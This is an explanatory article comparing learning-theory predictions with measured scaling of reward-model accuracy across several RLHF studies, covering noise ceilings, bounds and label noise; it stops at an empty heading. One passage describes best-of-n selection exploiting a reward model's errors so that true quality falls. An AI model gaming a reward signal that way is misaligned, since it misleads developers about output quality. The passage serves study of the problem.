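# Reward-model accuracy as data and models grow: what learning theory predicts and what is measured

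## What does a bound predict, and what does an accuracy curve show?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Developers train it to give higher scores to the responses people prefer, then use its scores as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train most chat assistants. The training data are comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person preferred. Developers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons outside its training set in which it scores the preferred response higher.

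*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), reports that reward-model accuracy rose by about 1.1% with each doubling of the number of comparisons and by about 1.8% with each doubling of the number of parameters. In textbook learning theory, the guaranteed error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data lowers it by less than the one before. The measured gain per doubling was steady instead. The guarantee also gets worse as parameters are added, whereas measured accuracy improved.

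A mismatch between a bound and a measured accuracy curve doesn't necessarily show that the theory is wrong, because a guarantee and a measurement are different things and are often expressed in different units.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers start from a pretrained language model and attach a "scalar head", a small final layer that outputs one number. The head usually reads the network's internal state at the last token of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Stiennon and colleagues used a language model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, and gave the head random starting weights. The method has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model that starts from a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear head and performed best when trained for a single pass through the comparisons.

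Some developers train only part of the network. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a language model of about a billion parameters and trains only a head of about one million parameters on the 8,000 comparisons. The "number of parameters" in a theorem normally means the number of trained parameters, which can be a thousand times smaller than the model's stated size.

The scores become probabilities through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it sets

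P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose the two scores are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 0.731, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response is 73.1%. Training minimises the log loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the observed label. If the annotator chose the first response, the loss on this comparison is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the annotator chose the second, it is −ln 0.269 = 1.313. Equal scores give each response a probability of 50%, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 whichever one the annotator chose.

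The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same losses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. It also describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a more complicated process of human judgement, whereas most of the theory assumes the model is exact.

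### Accuracy, the noise ceiling and excess error

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It depends only on which score is higher, while log loss also depends on the size of the gap, so log loss can change when accuracy does not. If 73.1% of annotators prefer the first response in the pair above, scores of 2 and 1 give an average log loss of 0.582, the lowest any model could achieve on that pair. Doubling both scores makes the model overconfident and raises the loss to 0.665, but accuracy stays at 73.1%. Applying a theorem about log loss to accuracy therefore requires a further step.

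The example also shows why accuracy cannot reach 100%. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) illustrate the general point with people's heights. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, then anyone who guesses the sex of people that tall from height alone will be wrong at least 40% of the time. The best possible rule, called the Bayes classifier, picks the likelier label for every input and still makes these errors. With comparisons, the unavoidable errors come from people who disagree about the same pair. If annotators split 90 to 10 on half the pairs in a test set and 60 to 40 on the rest, no predictor can have an expected accuracy above 75% on those labels.

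That figure is the noise ceiling, the highest pairwise accuracy that any predictor could reach. Excess error is the noise ceiling minus the model's accuracy. A reward model with 68% accuracy under a 75% ceiling has a raw error of 32 points, but learning can remove only the seven points that are excess error. Real ceilings are not known in advance. Stiennon and colleagues report that their own researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, but estimating a ceiling from an agreement rate requires further assumptions.

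### What a doubling of data buys

Learning theorists usually describe progress by an exponent. If excess error equals C·n^(−a) for some constant C, then a is the exponent, and doubling n multiplies the excess error by 2^(−a), whatever the values of C and n. Each doubling removes 16% of the excess error when a is 1/4, 29% when a is 1/2, and half when a is 1.

A log-linear gain raises accuracy by the same number of points at every doubling, like the 1.1 above. To compare the two descriptions, suppose a reward model has ten points of excess error at 8,000 comparisons (an invented starting value). Its excess error would then change as follows.

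| Pattern | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Exponent 1/2 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Exponent 1/4 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Log-linear, 1.1 points per doubling | 10.0 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

The log-linear row reaches zero excess error after about nine doublings, at roughly 4.4 million comparisons, and after that it would pass the noise ceiling. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of several decades of such measurements, calls logarithmic fits suspect because they eventually exceed the upper limit on accuracy. In the studies it covers, the form that most often fits well is a power law plus a constant, where the constant is the error that remains however much data is added.

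Over a short range, though, the two shapes are hard to tell apart. An exponent of 0.17 would reduce the same ten points to 8.9, 7.9 and 7.0 over three doublings, ending about a third of a point from the straight line. A log-linear gain may therefore just be a slow power law measured over a short range. Viering and Loog are nearly as wary of the power laws reported for deep networks. Many of those studies tried no competing formula and ran no statistical test, and Viering and Loog accept the power law only as a good candidate.

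### A bound, a minimax rate and a learning curve

Theory papers and experiments both speak of "the rate" at which error falls with n. They can mean three different things by it.

An upper bound is a guarantee that error will not exceed some quantity, for every data distribution that meets the stated assumptions. The classic example rests on uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give it in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

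|true error − training error| ≤ C·√((VC + ln(1/δ)) / n) for every function in the class.

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. If C is 1 and we ignore the logarithm, a guarantee of five percentage points at 64,000 comparisons requires a VC dimension of 160 or less. The smallest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained had 160 million parameters. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its parameter count, and for modern networks it is typically far above the number of training examples, so the formula permits an error above 100%. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is weaker than what we know before seeing any data.

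A minimax rate is a stronger kind of result. It is the error of the best possible learning method on the distribution that is worst for it, and for noiseless labels it is of the order of VC/n. Proving one takes both an upper bound for some method and a lower bound that no method can beat. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves both bounds for Bradley–Terry data. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, and measures the reward lost by a policy (a rule for choosing responses) derived from the learned weights. A cautious version of the usual training method loses at most a multiple of √(d/n) if the data cover the good responses well enough. On the hardest problems of that type, no method can do better than a smaller multiple of √(d/n), so improving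 the rate would require further assumptions.

A learning curve is the average error of one training procedure on one fixed distribution, as a function of the sample size n. Experimenters estimate it by training on larger and larger samples from the same source. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) points out that to observe a minimax rate instead, they would have to repeat the measurement on many distributions and keep only the worst result at each n.

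The worst distribution can change with n, so a bound can fall at a different rate from every curve beneath it. In an invented family of learning problems, numbered by k, the error on problem k after n examples is (1/k)·e^(−n/k), so every curve falls exponentially. For a given n, the worst problem is the one with k = n, where the error is 1/(e·n), or about 0.37/n. The best guarantee that covers the whole family therefore has an exponent of exactly 1, though no curve in the family has that shape. The error on problem 100 equals the guarantee at n = 100, but by n = 1,000 it is about 800 times smaller than the guarantee.

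Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, prove a version of this for noisy labels, the relevant case for human preferences. They study methods that pick the function with the fewest training errors. For a class with finite VC dimension, the worst-case excess error falls as n^(−1/2), but on any fixed distribution it eventually falls faster than that, and for a class with finitely many functions it falls exponentially. Any network architecture with 16-bit weights is technically a finite class, but that is no reason to expect exponential gains between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, because the constants depend on the distribution and the exponential rate may appear only at much larger sample sizes.

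A curve can also be flatter than a valid bound above it. Suppose a theorem guarantees at most 40 points of excess error at 8,000 comparisons, with an exponent of 1/2, and so about 14 points at 64,000. The log-linear row in the table stays below that guarantee at every sample size until its excess error reaches zero. The theorem would be true, but a reader who used its exponent as a forecast would expect gains that did not occur. Similarly, a bound that grows with the number of parameters allows larger models to do worse, but they may still do better. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore require more of a theory than a true bound. Their seven tests include whether the predicted error follows the measured error as the training set grows, and whether it captures differences between architectures.

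### What data can fix and what size can fix

Data and model size are supposed to act on different parts of the excess error. Write f̂ for the model that training produces, f* for the best model in the class (all the functions that the network could represent with some setting of its weights), and R for the error rate. Then, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf set it out,

excess error = [R(f̂) − R(f*)] + [R(f*) − R(Bayes classifier)].

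The first bracket is the estimation error, which some papers call stochastic error. It arises because a finite sample does not identify the best function in the class. The second is the approximation error, the amount by which even that best function may fall short of the Bayes classifier. More comparisons reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error, which is independent of the data (*Subjective Risk Decomposition*, 2026). The accuracy of a fixed-size model should therefore level off below the noise ceiling by the amount of the approximation error.

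Part of a reward model's approximation error may come from giving each response a single score. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce all three majorities, however large the network is.

A larger model can represent more functions, so its approximation error should be smaller. Its estimation error is usually said to be larger, because there are more functions to choose among. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes this as a common association, and its subtitle calls for textbooks to be updated. Together, the two claims give a U-shaped curve, in which total error falls and then rises as the model grows.

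If the estimation error is six points and scales as √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters, doubling d raises it to about 8.5 points. For accuracy to still rise by 1.8 points, the approximation error would have to fall by about 4.3 points at that doubling and by a similar amount at the next. An excess error of ten or twenty points would allow only a few such drops. Either the approximation error of small reward models is very large, or the estimation error of large ones does not grow with the parameter count as the formula predicts.

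## What did the first scaling fits find?

The gain of 1.8 points per doubling of parameters comes from a single experiment on summarising Reddit posts. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published measurements on other tasks. The groups that fitted a trend agree that accuracy rises by one to two points each time the data double. Their estimates of the gain from doubling model size differ more than fourfold, and one group found a dataset on which no simple trend held. The claim that reward models improve log-linearly comes from these results, and later studies have qualified it.

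### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the data and about 1.8 points with each doubling of model size, so doubling the model helped about as much as tripling the data. At those rates, the three doublings from the smallest dataset to the largest would add 3.3 points, and the roughly 6.3 doublings from the smallest model to the largest would add 11.4.

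The paper gives these gains as "~1.1%" and "~1.8%", which could mean percentage points or relative increases. At 70% accuracy, a relative increase of 1.8% would be only 1.3 points. The appendix allows a rough check, since it lists how often reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers on four sets of summaries. The larger model did better by 5.0, 2.2 and 4.9 points on three sets of Reddit summaries and by 1.7 points on news articles, an average of about 3.5 points. The larger model is 2.4 doublings bigger, so we would expect a gain of 4.3 points if the 1.8 is in percentage points and about 2.8 if it is relative. The average falls between the two, and each accuracy has a standard error of one to two points, so the check doesn't show which is meant. The figures are usually read as percentage points, but on either reading, doubling the model size raised accuracy more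 than doubling the data.

(The main text of the paper gives the smaller model 62.4% on news articles, which would make the gain there 4.1 points. The appendix gives it 64.8%, and lists 62.4% as the agreement between labellers and summary length alone, so the main text probably copied the wrong column.)

Noise can easily hide gains of this size. An accuracy near 70% measured on N comparisons has a standard error of about √(0.21/N), so reducing the error to half a percentage point takes about 8,400 test comparisons. Training also adds noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that the data order and the scalar head's starting weights both affected the result, so they trained with three to ten random seeds and kept the model that did best on part of the validation set. Picking the best of several runs raises the measured accuracy most where the runs vary most. If runs on small datasets vary more,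 which seems plausible, this selection would make the gain from more data look smaller than it is.

The team also filtered the validation labels used to select models, keeping only those from labellers who were confident enough that the researchers expected to agree with them 80% of the time. Accuracy should be higher on these labels than on unfiltered ones, so slopes can be compared between studies more reliably than accuracies. But each slope is an average, so accuracy may not have risen by the same amount at each doubling.

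### Answers written with a web browser

A year later, another OpenAI team found that reward-model accuracy depended much more on the amount of data than on model size. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and write long answers with references, and trained reward models on people's comparisons of those answers. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the parameters raised it by roughly 0.4%. At those rates, a model would have to be about 23 times larger to gain as much accuracy as it would from twice the data.

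That ratio is uncertain because Nakano and colleagues describe the trends with parameter count as noisier than those with data. They also used larger models, and their main systems had 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each doubling of size may help less once a model is already large, but a single slope can't show whether it does.

### A formula for helpfulness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked the practical question behind these measurements, which is whether to invest in a larger dataset or in larger models. At Anthropic, they had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and choose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They then trained seven reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size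 of the one before. They fitted the accuracy on the helpfulness data with this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D / (8·10⁴)),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons should therefore reach 72%.

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, each doubling of the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 point, and each doubling of the parameters adds about 0.5 points. The gain from data is then close to the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues found, but the gain from size is less than a third of theirs. With base-10 logarithms, the gains would be about 0.45 and 0.2 points, and the two studies would disagree on data too. In any base, doubling the data raises accuracy as much as making the model 4.4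 times larger. Doubling the data therefore helps more than doubling the model size, whereas the Reddit study found the reverse.

Random labelling errors can't explain why one slope matches and the other doesn't. Label quality did differ between the studies, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, well below the agreement rates in the Reddit study. But random errors shrink every gain in measured accuracy by the same factor, so they would have reduced the gain from data as well.

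The two groups also measured the effect of data differently. Stiennon and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate (the size of each update) over a training run. Bai and colleagues kept it fixed, made a single pass through the data and used the accuracy at points along the way to estimate the effect of dataset size. Because the model never sees a comparison twice, its accuracy after 20,000 comparisons is a fair estimate of what a dataset of that size would give at that learning rate. A run tuned for that size might do better, in which case the measured slope would be too steep.

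The standard split held out 5% of the data for testing, about 4,800 helpfulness comparisons. At that size, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, more than the gain from one doubling of parameters. The fit is more reliable than this suggests, because it pools seven models over about twelve doublings of size and tests them all on the same comparisons. Even so, the coefficients have only one or two significant digits.

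Like any log-linear trend, the formula can't hold indefinitely. With 100 billion parameters and natural logarithms, it reaches 100% accuracy at about 10¹³ comparisons, and it would pass the noise ceiling long before that. It would reach a ceiling of 80% at about 17 million comparisons and a ceiling of 75% at about 590,000.

Reward-model accuracy showed little sign of reaching a ceiling with the data developers had at the time. In Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models (2023), accuracy also had not leveled off by the end of the training data.

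### Where the formula failed

Bai and colleagues fitted their formula to the helpfulness data alone because the trends were less regular when they added the harmlessness data. To produce the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of each pair. For the combined data, Bai and colleagues describe the trends in data and model size only as roughly log-linear.

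The formula failed altogether on Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of Reddit summaries. The learning curves changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues concluded that simple scaling predictions were hard to formulate. They had used the same seven model sizes and training method as on their own data, so the comparisons in the dataset presumably caused the failure.

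A similar jump may have raised the figure of 1.8 points. The seven models in the original Reddit study ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, almost exactly the range in which Anthropic found the abrupt change. A straight line fitted across a jump has a steep slope, even if accuracy rises slowly on either side. That could explain why size appeared to matter so much more for Reddit summaries than for helpfulness, though neither group tested the idea.

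Bai and colleagues suggest that the jump may be related to the data having come from a 6-billion-parameter model. The original paper's count of its training data only weakly supports this. Of about 65,000 comparisons, fewer than 5,000 include a summary written by the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and most of the other machine-written summaries came from 1.3-billion-parameter models. However, the public release is larger than that training set, and the extra comparisons may contain more summaries from the larger model.

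### Pretraining on forum votes

Anthropic also trained its reward models on millions of comparisons that D in the formula doesn't count. This happened before the training on crowdworkers' choices, in a stage that *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls preference model pretraining. The comparisons came from public records of what people liked or rejected: the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted as suspected vandalism.

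Askell and colleagues tested whether this helped by training models with and without the extra stage, then fine-tuning both on 500 or 5,000 pairs from a new task. They averaged accuracy over seven tasks, including the Reddit summaries, a test of common-sense inference and five sets of ethical judgements. Large models that had been through the extra stage needed noticeably fewer pairs to do well, and the benefit seemed to grow with model size. The benefit appeared even when the forum data had no obvious similarity to the new task.

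The extra stage also worked better when the researchers converted the forum rankings into simple examples of good and bad responses. They suspect that a model that has learned one community's detailed ranking often has to unlearn it before it can learn another community's.

In theorems about reward models, the sample size usually includes only comparisons from the task itself. But a model that has already learned from millions of related pairs, such as forum votes, starts well above chance, and the fitted formula is consistent with that. If we extrapolate the formula far below the range of the data, it predicts that a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 55% accuracy after a single comparison. This is believable for a model with that earlier training, but not for one with no prior knowledge.

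The extra stage doesn't explain why size mattered less in Anthropic's fit than in the Reddit study. Its benefit grew with model size, so it should have increased the gain from size. The benefit may have faded by 80,000 comparisons, but that wouldn't make the gain smaller than it would have been without the stage.

### Labels from another model

Human labels are expensive, which limits how many combinations of data and model size anyone can test. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each pair of responses, they marked the one this "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

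With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a log loss close to that of guessing. With more, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Labeller disagreement can't explain the near-chance loss on small datasets, because the gold model always gives the same label to the same pair.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the models had taken too few training steps. Making four passes through a dataset instead of one made no difference to the quality of the responses that the reward model helped to select. A single pass through four times as many comparisons did substantially better, so the models had lacked new comparisons rather than training steps.

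More surprisingly, larger models did not need substantially less data to get past the threshold. The paper says this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of its setup. It also leaves out two models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which had near-chance accuracy and did not fit the trend.

Anthropic's formula does not predict this flat start, since it gives a model with 3 billion parameters about 64% accuracy after 2,000 comparisons. The tasks and labels differ, but pretraining probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic's models were pretrained on forum votes, while the reward models in the synthetic experiment started from ordinary GPT-3 checkpoints.

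If accuracy starts out flat, the straight lines in the other studies may show only part of an S-shaped curve. Accuracy begins near 50% for a model with no relevant training and must level off at or below the noise ceiling. Plotted against the logarithm of the data, a curve that is flat at both ends has a fairly straight stretch in the middle. The Reddit study began at 8,000 comparisons, two doublings above the threshold in the synthetic experiment, and stopped at 64,000, so it may have measured only that middle stretch.

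The synthetic experiment did produce a logarithmic trend in model size, but for a different quantity. Gao and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when developers select responses too aggressively with an imperfect reward model. In the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The true quality of the chosen response, as scored by the gold model, followed the formula

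R(d) = d·(α − β·d),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the output away from the language model's usual responses. Quality rises at first and then falls as selection exploits the reward model's errors. With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, α and β changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count.

Varying the amount of data in the experiment produced no equally clean pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes that the experiment yielded no explicit scaling law for the size of the preference dataset. So even with noiseless labels and tens of thousands of comparisons, there was no data exponent to compare with theory.

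### The measurements side by side

The table gives gains in percentage points of pairwise accuracy and assumes natural logarithms for the Anthropic formula.

| Study | Comparisons | Parameters | Gain per doubling of data | Gain per doubling of size | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000 to 64,000 | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 | Trained labellers comparing summaries |
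| Nakano and colleagues | Varying shares of one dataset | Several sizes of GPT-3 | 1.8 | 0.4, noisy | People comparing long answers |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | Up to about 90,000 | 13 million to 52 billion | 1.0 | 0.5 | Crowdworkers choosing between chat responses |
| Bai and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Public release of the Reddit data | 13 million to 52 billion | No simple fit | No simple fit | The labellers of the Reddit study |
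| Askell and colleagues | 500 and 5,000, after millions of forum pairs | 13 million to 52 billion | No fit | No fit | Existing datasets for seven tasks |
| Gao and colleagues | Up to 90,000 | 3 million to 3 billion | No fit; near chance below about 2,000 | No fit for accuracy | A reward model with 6 billion parameters |

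## Do later studies find the same trends?

Studies published since 2024 find some of the same trends. When the test comparisons come from the same source as the training data, accuracy still rises as data are added, and larger reward models usually do better. These studies also test reward models on comparisons from other sources, where more data improves accuracy on some tests, makes no difference on others and occasionally lowers it. The gains are most reliable for large models on questions with a correct answer, and weakest where the label reflects someone's taste. Statistical bounds normally assume that training and test comparisons come from the same distribution, so they do not apply to many of these newer results.

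### Fifteen million forum votes

In the largest experiment, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 15 million comparisons, more than 200 times as many as the Reddit study. They took up Anthropic's idea of pretraining on forum votes and tested whether this pretraining follows its own scaling law. They paired answers to the same Stack Exchange question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They then trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs. Each model saw every pair only once, and the learning rate stayed constant after a warm-up, so the results at each point in the run estimate what a smaller dataset would have given, as in Anthropic's experiment.

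The choice of forum affected accuracy more than any plausible increase in data would. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, it reached 76.7% on RMB, a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4. The same number of pairs from Reddit gave 59.5%. At one or two points per doubling, closing that gap would take between 9 and 17 doublings of the Reddit data. Pairs separated by one or two votes worked about as well as pairs separated by more than ten.

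Wang and colleagues measured log loss on twelve test sets, which they sorted into three groups. In the adversarial sets, the worse response looks good but contains a factual error, is off topic, or is incomplete. In the objective sets, one response is correct and the other is wrong. In the subjective sets, the label records which response a person or GPT-4 preferred. The table shows how the loss changed as training data increased.

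| Test sets | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (three sets) | Falls as a power law | Falls as a power law | Falls as a power law |
| Objective (six sets) | No improvement on any set | Falls weakly on two sets, rises on harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Subjective (three sets) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved on MBPP-Plus, a programming test, and IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions. Its loss rose on HumanEvalPack, another programming test, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Wang and colleagues call this pattern emergent because only the largest model benefits from more data on every objective set. Three model sizes are too few to show whether the benefit appears suddenly or gradually.

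Loss can rise without accuracy falling, so the results on GPQA may show overconfidence rather than less accurate rankings. If a reward model ranks 57% of pairs correctly, widening the gap between the two scores in every pair from 0.2 to 1 raises its log loss from 0.684 to 0.743 without changing any ranking.

The training loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, but the 72-billion-parameter model's loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, just as its gradients briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. They show the drop in only one model, and neither a power law nor a log-linear trend would predict it. They plot the power laws on the test sets without reporting fitted exponents, which limits comparison with theory.

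### Why more votes didn't help predict people's ratings

The noise ceiling doesn't explain why adding Stack Exchange votes left the curve flat on at least one subjective test set, because other models scored higher on it. That set contains comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' responses. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs reached 62.8% accuracy. A model of the same size trained on a curated dataset of about 800,000 comparisons reached 65.5%, and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset reached 67.6%.

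Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. Many raters favour long, heavily formatted responses, while their reward models relied less on length and formatting as training went on. To test this, they replaced the usual difference in scores with

R = α·D + β·Z,

where D is the difference in the reward model's scores and Z measures differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. They chose α and β to minimise the log loss on the test set, so that every model got the full benefit of any style preference in the labels. After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the comparisons labelled by people, though it remained slightly behind on those labelled by GPT-4.

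The correction didn't produce a trend with data, however. Because α rescales the scores, it should also have removed simple overconfidence, so overconfidence can't be the main explanation. On HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed written guidelines, the correction barely changed the results. Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect that forum voters and raters disagree about other qualities too.

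They found some support for this when they used the reward models to choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, the chosen responses kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is told only to pick the best output, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs. So for reward models trained on the same data, the point where more training stopped helping differed by four doublings depending on how a good response was defined.

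### A flat curve and a rising curve

Accuracy on held-out Stack Exchange pairs, which come from the same source as the training data, did improve with both data and model size. Wang and colleagues divided these pairs by length and found that nearly all the improvement came from pairs where voters had preferred the shorter answer. Accuracy on those pairs started at 57% and rose linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Where voters had preferred the longer answer, accuracy reached 82% very early and then stayed about the same.

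It seems the models quickly learned that longer answers tend to win, and that most of the remaining training went into learning the exceptions. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on these two groups, so its slope depends on the share of exceptions in the dataset. If the longer answer won 60% of the time (an invented figure), overall accuracy would start at 72%. Each extra point of accuracy on the other 40% would add 0.4 points to the total, so an overall gain of 1.1 points per doubling would require accuracy on the exceptions to rise by about 2.8 points.

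Two datasets could therefore show different gains per doubling even if the models learned the exceptions equally fast in both. A theory that treats all comparisons alike can't predict this effect. The effect may help explain why the early studies disagreed, although they didn't report their results by length.

### What forum votes are worth in later training

Developers rarely use a reward model trained only on forum votes, so it matters more in practice how much the votes help when they later train on better data. Wang and colleagues tested this with three datasets: HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback, with about 100,000, and a collection from the RLHFlow project, with about 800,000. The table shows the average style-corrected accuracy on eight objective tests, with and without earlier training on the 15 million forum pairs.

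| Later training data | 7 billion parameters, without → with votes | Gain | 72 billion parameters, without → with votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 67.3 → 69.9 | 2.6 | 69.7 → 74.9 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 68.1 → 70.1 | 2.1 | 72.2 → 75.5 | 3.3 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 72.4 → 74.0 | 1.6 | 78.1 → 79.0 | 0.8 |

The paper's own percentages are larger because they are relative changes. For example, it lists an increase from 60.75% to 69.30% on a coding test as 14.08%, though the difference is 8.55 points.

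The benefit shrinks as the later dataset grows, especially for the larger model. Pretraining on votes and then training on 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons gave better results than training on 100,000 UltraFeedback comparisons alone, but worse results than training on 800,000 from RLHFlow. By this measure, 15 million votes were as useful as between 100,000 and 800,000 curated comparisons. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the gains were 0.6 to 1.9 points and were again smallest with the largest dataset. So the votes helped the models predict people's ratings once the models had some training on similar ratings, even though adding more votes alone had not helped.

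### More data from one dataset

The three datasets above differ in content as well as size, so they don't form a learning curve. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on increasing shares of four public datasets, each with between 30,000 and 200,000 examples. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset rose with more data. It rose most on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with average gains of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling of the data, depending on the model.

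Gains from more data were smaller on the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Depending on the model, 10% to 25% of the dataset was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy. If we assume a final accuracy of 70%, the last 3.5 points took 2 to 3.3 doublings of the data, or roughly 1.1 to 1.8 points per doubling. That's close to the 1.0 points per doubling in Anthropic's own fit.

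In all four datasets, larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. Anthropic's formula doesn't fit this pattern because its separate, additive terms for data and model size predict the same gain from data at every model size. A power law in excess error can explain it. If each doubling removes 16% of the excess error, a model with ten points of excess error gains 1.6 points, while one with six points gains about 1.0. However, the models in this study came from different families with different pretraining, so size may not be the only cause.

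Shen and colleagues also tested the same reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets and tasks, more training data didn't raise accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. A reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than one trained on 140,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data. Shen and colleagues concluded that a dataset's composition may matter more than its size.

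WorldPM reports a similar case. Without forum pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.7% on RMB's harmlessness comparisons after training on HelpSteer2, but only 62.9% after training on the RLHFlow data, which is more than 100 times larger. The 72-billion-parameter model also scored about nine points lower after training on the larger dataset.

### How much do wrong labels cost?

Shen and colleagues also measured the reward models' accuracy after reversing some of the labels. They describe all four datasets as extremely robust, since accuracy stayed nearly the same until they had reversed 30% to 40% of labels. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

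Those percentages make the models look more accurate than they are, because guessing is right 50% of the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would reach 71% of that, and a model that keeps 79% of it is right only 55% of the time. But most results were above 90%, so reversing labels usually did much less damage than one might expect.

The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why. If 80% of people prefer the first response, reversing 30% of labels at random reduces its share of the labels to 62%. That is still a majority, so a model with enough data should still rank the pair correctly. But its predicted probabilities should move closer to 50%, and Shen and colleagues observed this. Wrong labels can therefore change log loss considerably with little effect on accuracy.

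Reversed labels make the ranking harder to learn. Reversing a share p of labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2p, so the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many comparisons. With p = 0.3, that is 6.25 times as many, or 2.6 doublings. At 1.1 points per doubling, accuracy would fall by about three points, so a model with 70% accuracy would drop to about 67%, or 96% of its original accuracy. The measured losses were mostly somewhat larger than this rough estimate.

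### Who provides the labels

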